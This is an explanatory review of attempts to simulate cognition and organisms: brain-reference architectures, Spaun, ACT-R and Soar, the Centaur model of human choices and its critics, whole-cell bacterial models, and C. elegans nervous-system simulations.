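3. The designer rejects the diagrams that conflict with findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development.

An advantage of this procedure is that it can start almost anywhere in the brain, because anatomical data exist for nearly all of it, at least in rodents. Experimenters usually identify a region's function by finding activity that varies with something they can observe, such as a reward or the animal's location, but this often fails deep inside the brain, where many signals mix.

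However, anatomy rules out far fewer designs than one would like. A diagram that passes the third step describes what the region might do, but the true account may be one the designer never thought of. More than one diagram can pass, and the initiative will register diagrams that contradict each other. This matters less for AGI than for neuroscience, because AGI only needs a design that works.

To build the software, programmers start with simple hand-written rules for each component and replace them one at a time with components that learn. If something goes wrong, the most recent replacement is the likely cause. They can also check the software against the brain, for instance by disabling one part and comparing the result with the symptoms of a patient who has damage in the corresponding brain region.

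A harder test would be to run a model of a region inside a living brain. Engineers have tried something close to this with an experimental memory prosthesis for the hippocampus, a structure that helps form new memories. The device records spikes from one group of cells, calculates how the next group should respond and stimulates it accordingly. The patient's own hippocampus still does much of the processing, so even a clear improvement in memory wouldn't show that the model could replace the region.

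### A worked example from the basal ganglia

Yamakawa illustrates the two diagrams with the actor-critic account of the basal ganglia. The critic estimates how much reward to expect in each situation, and the actor chooses what to do. Both learn from the prediction error δ from the previous section. The diagrams place the action values in part of the striatum, which is the main input to the basal ganglia. They place the source of the dopamine signal in a group of cells, the substantia nigra pars compacta.

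Suppose a monkey sees a green light, presses a lever and gets a drop of juice, which ends the trial. The juice counts as a reward of 1, and nothing follows it, so the next value is 0. The monkey's current estimate for the green light is 0.4. The error is

$$\delta = 1 + 0 - 0.4 = 0.6$$

The juice was better than expected, so dopamine rises. With a learning rate of 0.1, the critic adds a tenth of the error to its estimate:

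$$V_{\text{new}} = 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.46$$

The actor uses the same error to make pressing the lever more likely the next time the light is green. If the juice comes again, the error is 0.54 and the estimate rises to 0.514. If it doesn't, the error is −0.46 and the estimate falls to 0.414. When the juice arrives every time, the estimate approaches 1 and the error shrinks towards 0, so a reward the monkey fully expects causes almost no further learning.

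Spaun contains a spiking model of the basal ganglia that learns from unexpected reward. In its reward task, one of three options is rewarded 72 percent of the time and the others 12 percent, and the best option changes every 20 trials. Spaun switches to the new best option each time, which shows that this kind of learning can work in a spiking network that also performs many other tasks.

The basal ganglia are an easy case for the procedure, however, because researchers had worked out the actor-critic account before anyone drew the diagrams. The example shows that the two diagrams can express a known function, but finding an unknown one is a harder test.

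### How much of the brain the initiative has covered

By 2021, researchers had used the procedure on a few circuits. Yamakawa reports that they first used it to identify which part of the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, tracks an animal's position as it moves. Another study used it to interpret the signals between areas of the neocortex. Work was under way on eye movements, imagination and the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons whose function is uncertain.

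In a later design, *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of NY24CanonicalCorticalMicrocircuitsInference*, Yamauchi, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2025) propose that a six-layer circuit that recurs throughout the neocortex combines predictions with new evidence. Suppose a woman in a dim park thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the animal ahead is a dog and a 20 percent chance that it is a fox. If what she then sees is three times as likely if the animal is a fox than if it is a dog, the dog has a weight of 0.8 and the fox 0.6, and the probability of a dog falls to 57 percent. In this design, neurons in layer 4 signal the evidence, one type of neuron in layer 5 signals the prediction, and another type there signals the result.

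If this is right, it could explain much of the neocortex, since the same circuit appears in areas for vision, movement and thought. But Yamauchi and colleagues provide diagrams and data, not a running simulation. They also say that information about connections to inhibitory neurons is incomplete, and that they selected from the known connections those their computation required. This selection makes the anatomy less useful for ruling out a wrong design.

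Yamakawa's plan has four milestones: an anatomical diagram of nearly the whole brain, a component diagram with the same coverage, integrated software that covers both, and testing and improving that software in a virtual world. In February 2025 the initiative held a workshop on sharing and using the design data, announced in Yamakawa's *The 2nd International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop*. The published designs cover separate circuits and belong mostly to the first two milestones, so an integrated whole-brain system was probably still some way off.

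### Why these models haven't become general

Spaun is good evidence that models of many brain regions can work together. A single network handles vision, memory, choice and movement, and the errors in its parts don't add up to make its output meaningless. This supports the fourth premise of the argument for this route, at least for about twenty simplified areas and a few symbols.

Spaun is much weaker evidence that the approach will lead to AGI. Eliasmith and colleagues say that it can't learn completely new tasks. Most of its connections stay fixed while it runs, and the rest change only in the reward task. In the other tasks, it holds new information in the activity of its neurons, and the information fades from working memory over about five seconds. Unlike a person, Spaun doesn't get better at mental arithmetic with practice.

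New abilities therefore have to come from the modellers. Adding the reasoning task took only 900 extra neurons in the basal ganglia and thalamus, because it reused the existing memory and vision areas, whereas a new memory area would need about 200,000. But the modellers still had to work out how to solve the task with those areas. They needed a clever idea about number vectors to make Spaun fill in the blank in 3 4 ?, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a task like negotiating a lease.

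The Neural Engineering Framework can't supply these ideas. Researchers can use it to build almost any function into spiking neurons, but, according to the supplement, it doesn't determine which functions the brain computes. Braitenberg described the difficulty of finding them. The Whole Brain Architecture procedure narrows the search, but people still have to propose the candidates.

More computing power would help with some of the limitations. Eliasmith and colleagues see no obstacle in principle to adding missing areas and richer concepts, and they may be right. However, Spaun 2.0 has about 2.6 times as many neurons as the original but does only 1.5 times as many tasks. It has 6.6 million neurons, while a human brain has roughly 86 billion, about 13,000 times as many. If someone has to design each new ability, a bigger computer will run the model faster, but people will still have to work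 out what to add.

Yamakawa's alternative is to combine programs written for different tasks. If two of them contain a component for the same brain region, programmers can keep the better one or design a new one that does both jobs. In 2021 this was still a plan. It would be hardest to carry out for the most important regions, such as the prefrontal cortex. These regions take part in nearly everything a person does, so a single component would have to serve hundreds of tasks.

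Eliasmith's group built Spaun mainly to explain how brains produce behaviour and to find principles that engineers can use, so it would be unfair to call it a failed attempt at AGI. Spaun forgets the middle of a list as people do, which is a success for that purpose. A general system would also need a way to acquire abilities that its designers never worked out, and neither Spaun nor the initiative's published designs provide one.

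## Can the steps of human thinking be simulated without modelling the brain?

Psychologists were writing programs that imitate the steps of human thinking long before anyone could simulate a large network of neurons. If general intelligence depends on these steps and not on the cells that carry them out, a program with the right steps would be AGI even if it didn't model neurons.

Researchers can write the steps down in a cognitive architecture. More recently, some have instead trained a language model on records of people's choices in experiments, without specifying the steps.

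### How ACT-R works

ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues developed over several decades, is one of the best-known cognitive architectures. It has two long-term memories. Declarative memory holds facts, such as 4 + 3 = 7. Procedural memory holds if-then rules, such as "if the goal is to add two numbers and both are known, retrieve the sum from declarative memory".

ACT-R also has modules for vision, speech, hand movements and the current goal. Each module has a buffer that holds one item at a time, and the rules can read only the buffers. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) relates this limit to human awareness, which includes the object a person is attending to and the fact they have just recalled, but not everything in view or in memory.

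ACT-R runs in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. In each cycle it finds the rules whose conditions match the buffers and fires only one of them. If several match, it picks the one that has been most useful so far, with some randomness. The rule then changes a buffer or sends a request to a module. The modules can work at the same time.

ACT-R has no built-in arithmetic. A modeller has to supply the facts and rules for each task, so *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) distinguishes an architecture from the models people build on it.

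### How ACT-R adds 4 and 3

Suppose a girl who is learning to add sees "4 + 3" on a card and says "seven". A simple ACT-R model of her might go through these steps:

| Step | Time (ms) | Total (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: look at the first digit | 50 | 50 |
| Vision identifies the 4 | 85 | 135 |
| Rule: look at the second digit | 50 | 185 |
| Vision identifies the 3 | 85 | 270 |
| Rule: ask memory for 4 + 3 | 50 | 320 |
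| Memory returns 4 + 3 = 7 | 230 | 550 |
| Rule: say the answer | 50 | 600 |
| Speech begins | 200 | 800 |

The times for rules and vision are ACT-R's usual values, and the 200 milliseconds for speech is an assumption. The memory step varies most, because it depends on how active the fact is:

$$A = \ln\left(\sum_k t_k^{-d}\right) + \sum_j W_j S_j + \varepsilon$$

Here *t*<sub>k</sub> is the number of seconds since the *k*th time the girl used the fact, and *d* is the rate of forgetting, usually 0.5. In the second term, *W*<sub>j</sub> is the attention she gives to each item in front of her, and *S*<sub>j</sub> is how strongly that item is associated with the fact. The last term is random noise.

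Suppose she has used the fact three times, 4, 25 and 100 seconds ago. With *d* at 0.5, each use counts for one divided by the square root of its age, so the sum is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. Its logarithm is −0.22. If the digits on the card add 1.0 and the noise happens to be zero, the activation is 0.78. The retrieval time is then

$$T = F e^{-A} = 0.5 \times e^{-0.78} \approx 0.23 \text{ seconds}$$

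where *F* is a constant, which this example sets at half a second.

If she instead first sees the card ten minutes later, without using the fact in the meantime, the three uses are 604, 625 and 700 seconds old. The activation falls to −1.13 and retrieval takes about 1.55 seconds, so the model predicts that she will start to answer after about 2.1 seconds instead of 0.8. If the activation fell below a set threshold, retrieval would fail. For that case, the modeller could add rules that make the model count up from 4, which would take many more cycles.

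An experimenter can check these predictions with a stopwatch. But a modeller can adjust *F* and the strengths of association to fit the data, so matching one average time is weak evidence for the model. The evidence is stronger if the same values also predict the times for other sums and delays.

Brain scans provide another check, because ACT-R's developers have assigned its buffers to brain regions. According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, an ACT-R model can predict how the timing and size of a region's response will differ between conditions. Researchers must estimate the general shape of each region's response, but they don't adjust anything to fit these differences. For example, the slow retrieval after ten minutes should produce a larger response than the fast one in the region assigned to memory retrieval.

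### Soar and the Common Model of Cognition

Soar has a similar structure to ACT-R but a different purpose. Laird, who has led the development of Soar, writes in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) that ACT-R's main goal is to model human behaviour, while Soar's is to build general AI agents.

Soar tests all its rules in parallel, and every rule that matches can fire. The rules propose actions, called operators, and supply preferences for choosing among them. Soar then selects one operator per cycle. For 4 + 3, one rule might propose recalling the answer and another counting.

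If the rules don't settle the choice, Soar reaches an impasse and turns to the smaller problem of choosing between the options, perhaps by predicting what each would lead to. It then stores the result as a new rule, so it won't get stuck in the same place again. Soar therefore depends less on its programmers than a system whose rules never change. However, what it learns this way follows from knowledge it already had, and someone still has to supply that knowledge or give Soar a way to acquire it.

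In 2017, Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom described what they thought such architectures had in common, now called the Common Model of Cognition. It has five components: perception, action, working memory, long-term memory for facts and long-term memory for procedures. It has no separate module for planning or reasoning. The model runs in cycles, which take about 50 milliseconds in people, and makes one deliberate choice per cycle. A person who spends ten minutes on a crossword clue goes through about 12,000 cycles, each of which changes working memory a little.

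If the Common Model is right, engineers know roughly which parts a humanlike AGI would need. They would still have to work out what knowledge to put in its memories and how the system could acquire most of that knowledge itself.

### Testing the Common Model with brain scans

Although the Common Model describes functions and not anatomy, researchers have matched its components to brain regions. *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, a study of people with Parkinson's disease, gives the mapping:

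| Component | Brain regions |
|---|---|
| Perception | Visual, auditory and other sensory cortex |
| Action | Motor cortex |
| Working memory | Prefrontal cortex |
| Memory for facts | Hippocampus and nearby temporal lobe |
| Memory for procedures | Basal ganglia |

The Common Model then predicts which brain regions should influence which others. Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested these predictions in 2021 with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They used scans from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection, of 200 people doing seven kinds of task.

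Stocco and colleagues used dynamic causal modelling, which starts with a diagram of a few brain regions and the influences between them. Software adjusts the strength of each influence until the diagram reproduces the measured signals as closely as possible. Researchers then compare diagrams by how well they explain the data, with a penalty for unnecessary complexity. Stocco and colleagues compared the Common Model with six alternatives. Three were hierarchies, in which signals pass through the regions in order, and three had one central region connected to all the others. The Common Model did best on every task.

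*The Structured Mind at Rest* extends the test to people resting in the scanner. Since there were no task events to analyse, the researchers used simulated ones. They also chose the brain regions from the combined results of many earlier studies, whereas Stocco and colleagues had located them separately for each task. The Common Model again fitted better than the six alternatives.

These results support the broad layout, and it is encouraging that it did best on such different tasks. But the model was compared with only six other simple diagrams. The scans also can't show whether the brain uses if-then rules or works in 50-millisecond cycles, because the project's scanners took one image every 720 milliseconds, or about one every 14 cycles.

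### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues built a model called Centaur without specifying any mental steps. They took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, and trained it further to predict what people would do in psychology experiments.

The training data, Psych-101, cover 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The researchers rewrote each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, each choice and any feedback. They trained Centaur to predict only the choices. They kept Llama's own parameters fixed and added new ones equal to 0.15 percent of the original number. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

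Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. Guessing evenly between two options scores 0.69. They also tested Centaur on experiments that weren't in the training data:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological model |
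|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A score of 0.44 means the model assigned a probability of about 64 percent to the choice the person made, and 0.56 means about 57 percent. Where the researchers had a specialised model for an experiment, Centaur beat it in all but one case. The new story replaced treasure-hunting spaceships with magic carpets, which changed the words but not the structure of the task. Logical reasoning was a bigger change, and Centaur assigned people's answers a probability of only about 19 percent, compared with Llama's 15 percent.

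But the specialised models were at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each participant separately, but Binz and colleagues used one set of parameters for everyone because they wanted to predict people the models hadn't seen. Centaur could adjust to a new person by reading their earlier choices in the text.

Binz and colleagues also found signs that Centaur resembles people in more than its choices. Its uncertainty about a choice helped predict how long people took to make it. Its internal activity predicted brain scans better than Llama's did, although the improvement was very small on a sentence-reading task. Neither result shows that Centaur goes through the same steps as a person. People tend to be slower when a choice is difficult, so any model whose uncertainty rises with difficulty will partly predict their response times.

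### Does Centaur think like the people it predicts?

A model can predict people's choices well even if it has little to do with how they make them. Suppose a woman chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The left one pays out more often at first, but the odds reverse halfway through, and after a few losses she switches to the right one for good. A program that always predicts she will repeat her last choice will be right on 98 of her last 99 choices, but if it has to play the game itself, it will stay on the left machine even after the odds reverse.

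Centaur sometimes behaved like this when Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, made it play a similar game using its own earlier choices. In some runs it never switched machines, and in others it seemed to choose at random. On average it adapted less clearly than Llama, although it was better at predicting the next choice. The comparison data for this game came from a simple learning model, not people, but the other two tests used human data. In one, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, and Centaur didn't reproduce this. In the other, a card-sorting test, players have to notice when the sorting rule changes, and Centaur kept using the old rule much more often than people do.

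Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the exploration game by itself and reported that its rewards and level of exploration were similar to people's. Namazova and colleagues instead measured how often it made the best choice as the game went on. Both results could be correct, since a player can earn a normal total without making humanlike choices.

Other critics removed parts of the text given to Centaur to see which parts it was using. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) found that Centaur could beat the specialised models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them on other tasks without the person's earlier choices. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested three changes on four tasks. Without the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. With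 only the list of choices, it beat them on two. The third change replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". Centaur mostly didn't follow the order and again beat the specialised models on all four.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions. The "J" test is weak evidence for this, because Centaur is meant to predict a person's next choice, and the rest of the text showed a person who wasn't following the test's instruction. The test with only the list of choices is stronger evidence, since people can't do a task they know nothing about. But on all four tasks Centaur did worse with each altered version than with the original text, so it was using more than the sequence of choices.

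Some critics think that even perfect predictions of behaviour wouldn't show how people think. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it, and that Centaur lacks the basic limits of human thinking. For instance, people who hear a long list of digits soon forget some of them, but a language model can look back at every digit in its text. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether matching people's behaviour is evidence that a model shares their mental mechanisms.

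Turning experiments into text also creates a problem. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) gives the example of the Go/No-Go task, in which people press a button for one signal and hold back for another. Psych-101 includes about 150,000 trials of it. To learn the task as Centaur did, a person would have to read roughly 135,000 recorded choices before making any. People find it hard to hold back a button press because they have only a fraction of a second to do it, and a written version removes that difficulty.

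### Follow-up work in 2026

Centaur's developers don't seem to have published a point-by-point reply, but some of them still defend a narrower use for it. Their paper *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) says that models like Centaur can generate data that are often hard to tell from human data. They are also adding more kinds of experiment and more information about each participant to the training data.

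*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an answer. Three of its authors worked on Centaur, and one, Younes Strittmatter, co-wrote the critique with Namazova. They accept that Centaur differs from people in some ways, but argue that it can still help psychologists find theories. Their system used language models to propose theories and design experiments about how people choose between two products with several ratings each. Centaur stood in for the participants. After each round, the system rewrote whichever of two competing theories had done worse.

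After 25 rounds, Jagadish and colleagues tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real people. The better theory's predictions of the share of people choosing a given product were off by about 14 percentage points (root-mean-square error). Predictions from a well-known older theory, that people choose using the most reliable rating that differs between products, were off by about 33. Those from theories the same system had found using human participants were off by about 13, but these theories had the advantage of being derived from the same ten experiments.

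So Centaur can be useful without faithfully copying a person, because it only has to be accurate enough to show which theory is better. But this was one run on one kind of task, and the task suited Centaur because it resembled some of the training data, gave no feedback and didn't depend on earlier choices. This avoided some of the weaknesses critics had found. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants when the experiments move further from the training data or the theories become hard to tell apart.

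*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) re-examines whether such models take shortcuts. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, then hid the details of what people saw and what feedback they got, while keeping their choices and the layout of the text. This removed 75.7 percent of what the models had gained from training and made their predictions worse than chance. Some of the drop may have occurred because the altered text was strange, but the drop is hard to explain if the models relied only on patterns in earlier choices.

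They also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur at predicting new people in familiar experiments. On unfamiliar experiments, however, only three of their fourteen models did better than the best language model without this training. Learning to predict people in 160 experiments evidently doesn't ensure that a model will predict them well in a new one.

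### Predicting choices, reproducing thought and having general ability

Suppose a boy adds 8 and 6 by counting up from 8, and says "fourteen". A program trained on many children's answers could predict this without adding anything. A program that reproduces his thinking would have to count too, so it would be slower on 8 + 6 than on 8 + 2 and would sometimes be off by one. A pocket calculator adds much better than he does, but we can't use it to learn what he will say or how he gets there. Predicting what people choose, reproducing how they choose it and being able to do the task are therefore different achievements, and general ability requires the last across nearly every task people do.

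ACT-R has the best claim to reproducing how people think, because its models specify each step and its duration, and experiments can prove them wrong. But two different sets of rules might predict the same times, and the evidence covers only tasks that someone has modelled. ACT-R hasn't shown general ability. As with Spaun, people have to work out how to do each new task before the model can do it.

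Soar is meant to have general ability and can learn new rules, but no Soar agent has come close to doing the range of jobs a person can. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* notes that agents built on Soar, ACT-R and many other architectures demonstrate only some of the abilities claimed for them in theory. The brain-scan results support the way the parts are connected, but they don't show what a system built from those parts can do.

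Centaur, a single model, can predict people's choices in many different experiments, at least when the experiments resemble its training data, but this doesn't show that it makes those choices as people do. Oh and Gobet say that models like it aren't theories of thinking in the way that ACT-R and Soar are. They suggest using such models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, so that psychologists know how much a better theory could still explain.

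Centaur has broad abilities, but most of them came from Llama. Binz and colleagues found that the extra training left its scores on standard AI tests about the same and raised some of them. Training a model to predict people can even make it less capable. If 70 percent of people get a logic problem wrong, a perfect model of their choices has to give the wrong answers a total probability of 70 percent.

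## Which whole organisms have been simulated, from bacteria to fish?

Spaun and the cognitive architectures each reproduce a small part of what people do. Another way to test the simulation path is to try to model all of a much simpler organism. If researchers can't yet simulate a working worm from a map of its 302 neurons, they are unlikely to simulate a working person from a map of 86 billion. The organisms tried so far include bacteria, which have no neurons; the worm; and young fish, which have about 100,000.

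### A bacterium with 525 genes

In *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype*, Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues (2012) modelled *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium that infects the human urinary and genital tracts. Their model accounts for every gene whose function biologists had identified and uses more than 1,900 measured values from over 900 publications. According to *Multi-scale models of whole cells*, modellers chose this bacterium mainly because it has one of the smallest known genomes.

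They divided the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and making proteins, and wrote a separate submodel for each. The submodels use different mathematics because biologists understand some processes much better than others. For example, the metabolism submodel calculates a set of reaction rates that balance, while the breakdown of RNA and proteins is modeled as a series of random events.

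Sixteen state variables connect the submodels. They record the condition of the cell, including its shape, its surroundings and how many of each molecule it contains. For each simulated second, the program does three things:

1. It divides the shared supplies among the submodels.
2. It runs each submodel separately, using the values that the others produced in the previous second.
3. It updates the state variables with the results.

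Suppose the cell has 900 units of energy to spend, but RNA synthesis needs 400 and protein synthesis needs 800. If the program divides the energy in proportion to need, RNA synthesis gets 300 and protein synthesis gets 600, so both make less than they would with enough energy. A long shortage would slow the whole cell, even though neither submodel contains the other's equations. The method assumes that the processes hardly affect one another within one second. The program repeats the loop thousands of times, until the cell divides.

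The simulated cells matched the real ones in doubling time and chemical composition, but Karr and colleagues had used data like these to build the model. They also compared it with data they hadn't used. The model correctly predicted that over 100 times as much material flows through the main pathway for breaking down sugar as through two smaller pathways. Its concentrations of small molecules were within a factor of ten of measured ones for every molecule in one data set, but for only 70 percent in a newer one. A factor of ten is a loose test, and the concentrations were measured in a different bacterium, *E. coli*.

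The wait before DNA copying began varied by 64.3 percent between simulated cells, and the copying time by 38.5 percent, but the whole cell cycle varied by only 9.4 percent. Nobody had built this consistency into the model. Cells that started copying late tended to copy faster, which Karr and colleagues attribute to metabolism.

Some of the model's predicted growth rates didn't match those of real strains that each had one disrupted gene. The researchers used these mismatches to form ten hypotheses, and experiments confirmed the model's new predictions about the speeds of particular reactions. Some of the published measurements were also unreliable. For example, the measured amount of DNA per cell was less than a third of what the chromosome must weigh.

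According to *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*, simulating a single cell division took about ten hours on a cluster of 128 processor cores, roughly as long as the real cell takes to divide. That amount of computing is manageable, but the model is hard to understand. *Understanding Metabolic Flux Behaviour in Whole-Cell Model Output* says it has so many interacting parameters that researchers have to treat it as a black box, even though its individual rules are biologically valid. Moravec had a similar worry about simulated brains.

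### The minimal cell JCVI-Syn3A

More recent work also models three-dimensional space, in simulations of JCVI-Syn3A, a bacterium that engineers stripped down to 493 genes. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* found support for 98 percent of the reactions in the bacterium's metabolic network, but also found 30 essential genes whose function was unclear. Modellers can't write mechanisms for those genes, so even the simplest cell model has gaps.

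Researchers then added one part at a time. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* describes a model that follows the cell's reactions through a whole cycle. The model takes the cell's shape and the positions of its ribosomes, which make proteins, from microscope images. *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell* adds the chromosome as a string of beads, each representing ten base pairs, the "letters" of DNA.

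Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, combined these parts and simulated the complete life of the cell, including growth and division. The model reproduces the measured doubling time, number of ribosomes and lifetime of RNA messages. Chance events make every simulated cell different, so the model can predict how unequal two daughter cells will be.

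According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, the simulated cell cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one, which lasts 105 minutes. Each run took six days on two graphics processors, one of them just for the DNA, so the simulation ran about 80 times slower than the living cell.

Some of this agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the modellers supplied several of the rates. They set the speed of DNA copying at 100 base pairs per second, based on measurements in *Mycoplasma*. At that speed, two copying machines that start at the same point and go opposite ways round a chromosome of 543,000 base pairs finish in about 45 minutes, almost exactly the time in the simulation. The modellers also used imaging data to constrain the growth of the membrane.

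The cell must also send one chromosome to each daughter. Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten (2026) explain in *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* that the model did this by pulling the two chromosomes apart with a force that has no counterpart in the real cell. They then tried to separate the chromosomes without that force, in a simpler model that kept the chromosome but replaced metabolism with growth curves.

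Real cells contain SMC complexes, protein machines that pull DNA into loops. In the simpler model, the chromosomes usually separated if the machines pulled enough of the DNA into loops, as measured by

$$\text{loop coverage} = \frac{N v \tau}{L}$$

Here *N* is the number of machines, *v* is their speed, τ is how long each one stays on the DNA and *L* is the length of the chromosome. With 20 machines that travel at 500 base pairs per second and stay on for 50 seconds, the coverage is 500,000 / 543,379, or 0.92. Separation generally needed a coverage above 1. The two exceptions were this case, in which the chromosomes separated at 0.92, and another in which they failed to separate at 1.29.

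So the artificial force may be unnecessary, but the new model needed an artificial step of its own. The looping squeezed the DNA into a tighter ball than microscope images show, so the modellers pushed it apart by temporarily tripling the strand's thickness, and they did this repeatedly. Maytin and colleagues argue that the DNA would reach a similar shape without this step if they could simulate it for longer. They accept that the step may instead be making up for physics the model leaves out.

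None of these models follows individual atoms. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) describes how a simulation might get closer to that level. *Compartment-guided assembly of large-scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a starting arrangement for such a simulation, with 7,193 proteins and 34,693 smaller molecules. The arrangement is about half as wide as the real cell, so it has about an eighth of its volume.

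### From one cell to a brain

We would learn little about thinking from even a perfect model of a bacterium, because bacteria have no neurons. The model couldn't show how neurons are wired together, how synapses store memories or how a network coordinates behaviour. Someone with an equally complete model of one human neuron would still need to know what it connects to.

The cell models offer some support for building a whole from separate parts. Karr and colleagues' 28 submodels worked together without their errors ruining the result. However, the modellers had adjusted the parameters to make the submodels consistent, and it is much easier to check whether a simulated cell grows and divides than to check a plan or a conversation.

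Researchers also could not simply extend these models to a nervous system. Syn3A has a volume of about 0.07 cubic micrometres just before it divides. The body of an adult *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, takes up at least 2 million cubic micrometres, about 30 million times as much. People who model nervous systems therefore have to leave out most of the molecules.

### Why a map of the worm wasn't enough

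The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986, after 15 years of work. The map lists about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 contacts with muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts between neurons. Forty years later, no digital worm can do everything a real one does, which includes crawling, searching for food, following trails of salt, sleeping and learning to avoid smells it associates with harm.

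One reason is that the map doesn't show whether each synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. Suppose a neuron that detects salt connects to one neuron that bends the head left and another that bends it right. The bends cancel out if both synapses excite, but the worm turns if one inhibits, and the map is the same in both cases. The map also doesn't show how strong the synapses are. A 2019 remapping estimated their strength from their size, but a synapse's size is only a clue to its effect.

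Modellers also don't know enough about the worm's neurons themselves. Zanichelli and colleagues report that only a few are thought to fire spikes, and that many of the others seem to send signals that rise and fall smoothly. The leaky integrate-and-fire model fits these neurons poorly. Researchers can measure a neuron's electrical properties directly with a fine glass electrode, but they have to cut open the worm and hold it still, and can measure only one or a few cells at a time.

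Many signals travel outside synapses. The worm makes over 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that one neuron releases and others detect, sometimes at a distance. Biologists have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptides and receptors. In a 2023 experiment, researchers activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't follow the paths expected from the wiring, because so many travelled outside synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides as of September 2025.

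Recordings of neural activity could fill some of these gaps, but they are incomplete too. Researchers usually use calcium imaging, in which neurons are engineered to make a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the neuron is active. The worm's neurons bend and squash as it crawls, which makes them hard to keep track of. One of the largest data sets covers about 60 freely moving worms and roughly 150 neurons in the head, or half the worm's neurons, at fewer than two images per second.

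As many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can also differ between worms, even those of the same age and sex. The 1986 map combined parts of several animals, including a larva and a male. A modeller who takes the wiring from one worm and the activity from another might therefore be combining two different circuits. But the neurons are nearly the same in every worm, so researchers can still combine measurements of a particular neuron from many animals.

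### OpenWorm and later worm models

OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011, tried to simulate the worm from its ion channels up to its moving body. Since researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, the project had to estimate many values from similar channels in other animals. The simulated worm can crawl. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the muscles but none return from the body, so the simulated worm can't sense its movement or react to a smell.

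BAAIWorm (2024) closes the loop between sensing and movement. It reuses OpenWorm's body model and some of its neuron shapes, and adds a simulated environment. The simulated worm senses a chemical, its neurons drive 96 muscles, and the movement changes what it senses next. It approaches food in a zigzag, as real worms do. The model includes 136 neurons, each divided into many compartments, and 14 types of ion channel.

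Its developers checked five model neurons against electrode recordings and set the others by grouping them with neurons of similar function. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings. The correlation between two neurons' activity in the model typically differs from the recorded one by about 0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1. Fitting the recordings doesn't show that the synapses are right. The zigzag is better evidence, but it is only one behaviour. The model also includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, far short of the 90 percent that would make it a whole-brain model.

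In 2024, Simeon and colleagues tried to predict the worm's neural activity without modelling its biology. They trained several kinds of artificial neural network on recordings from 284 worms, and the best could predict what the neurons would do for up to about 20 seconds. The networks improved steadily with more data. If that trend holds, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms. Such a network is a simulation, not an emulation, and has no body or senses.

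### Measuring what each neuron does

In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed to fill the gaps with experiments that would work out how the activity of every neuron in the worm depends on the signals it receives. The main tool would be optogenetics, in which researchers give neurons a light-sensitive protein so that light can switch them on or off.

Stimulation helps because recordings alone can't show what causes what. If neuron B is always active just after neuron A, A may be driving B, or a third neuron may be driving both with different delays. If a flash of light activates only A, and B then becomes active, A must affect B, either directly or through other neurons.

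The 2023 experiment in the worm's head was a large step in this direction. For 302 neurons there are about 91,000 pairs to test, counting A's effect on B and B's effect on A separately, and the experiment covered about a quarter of them. But stimulating one neuron at a time misses cases where C responds only when A and B are active together. There are 45,451 ways to choose two neurons to stimulate together, and about 4.5 million ways to choose three. A neuron's response can also depend on whether the worm is hungry or asleep.

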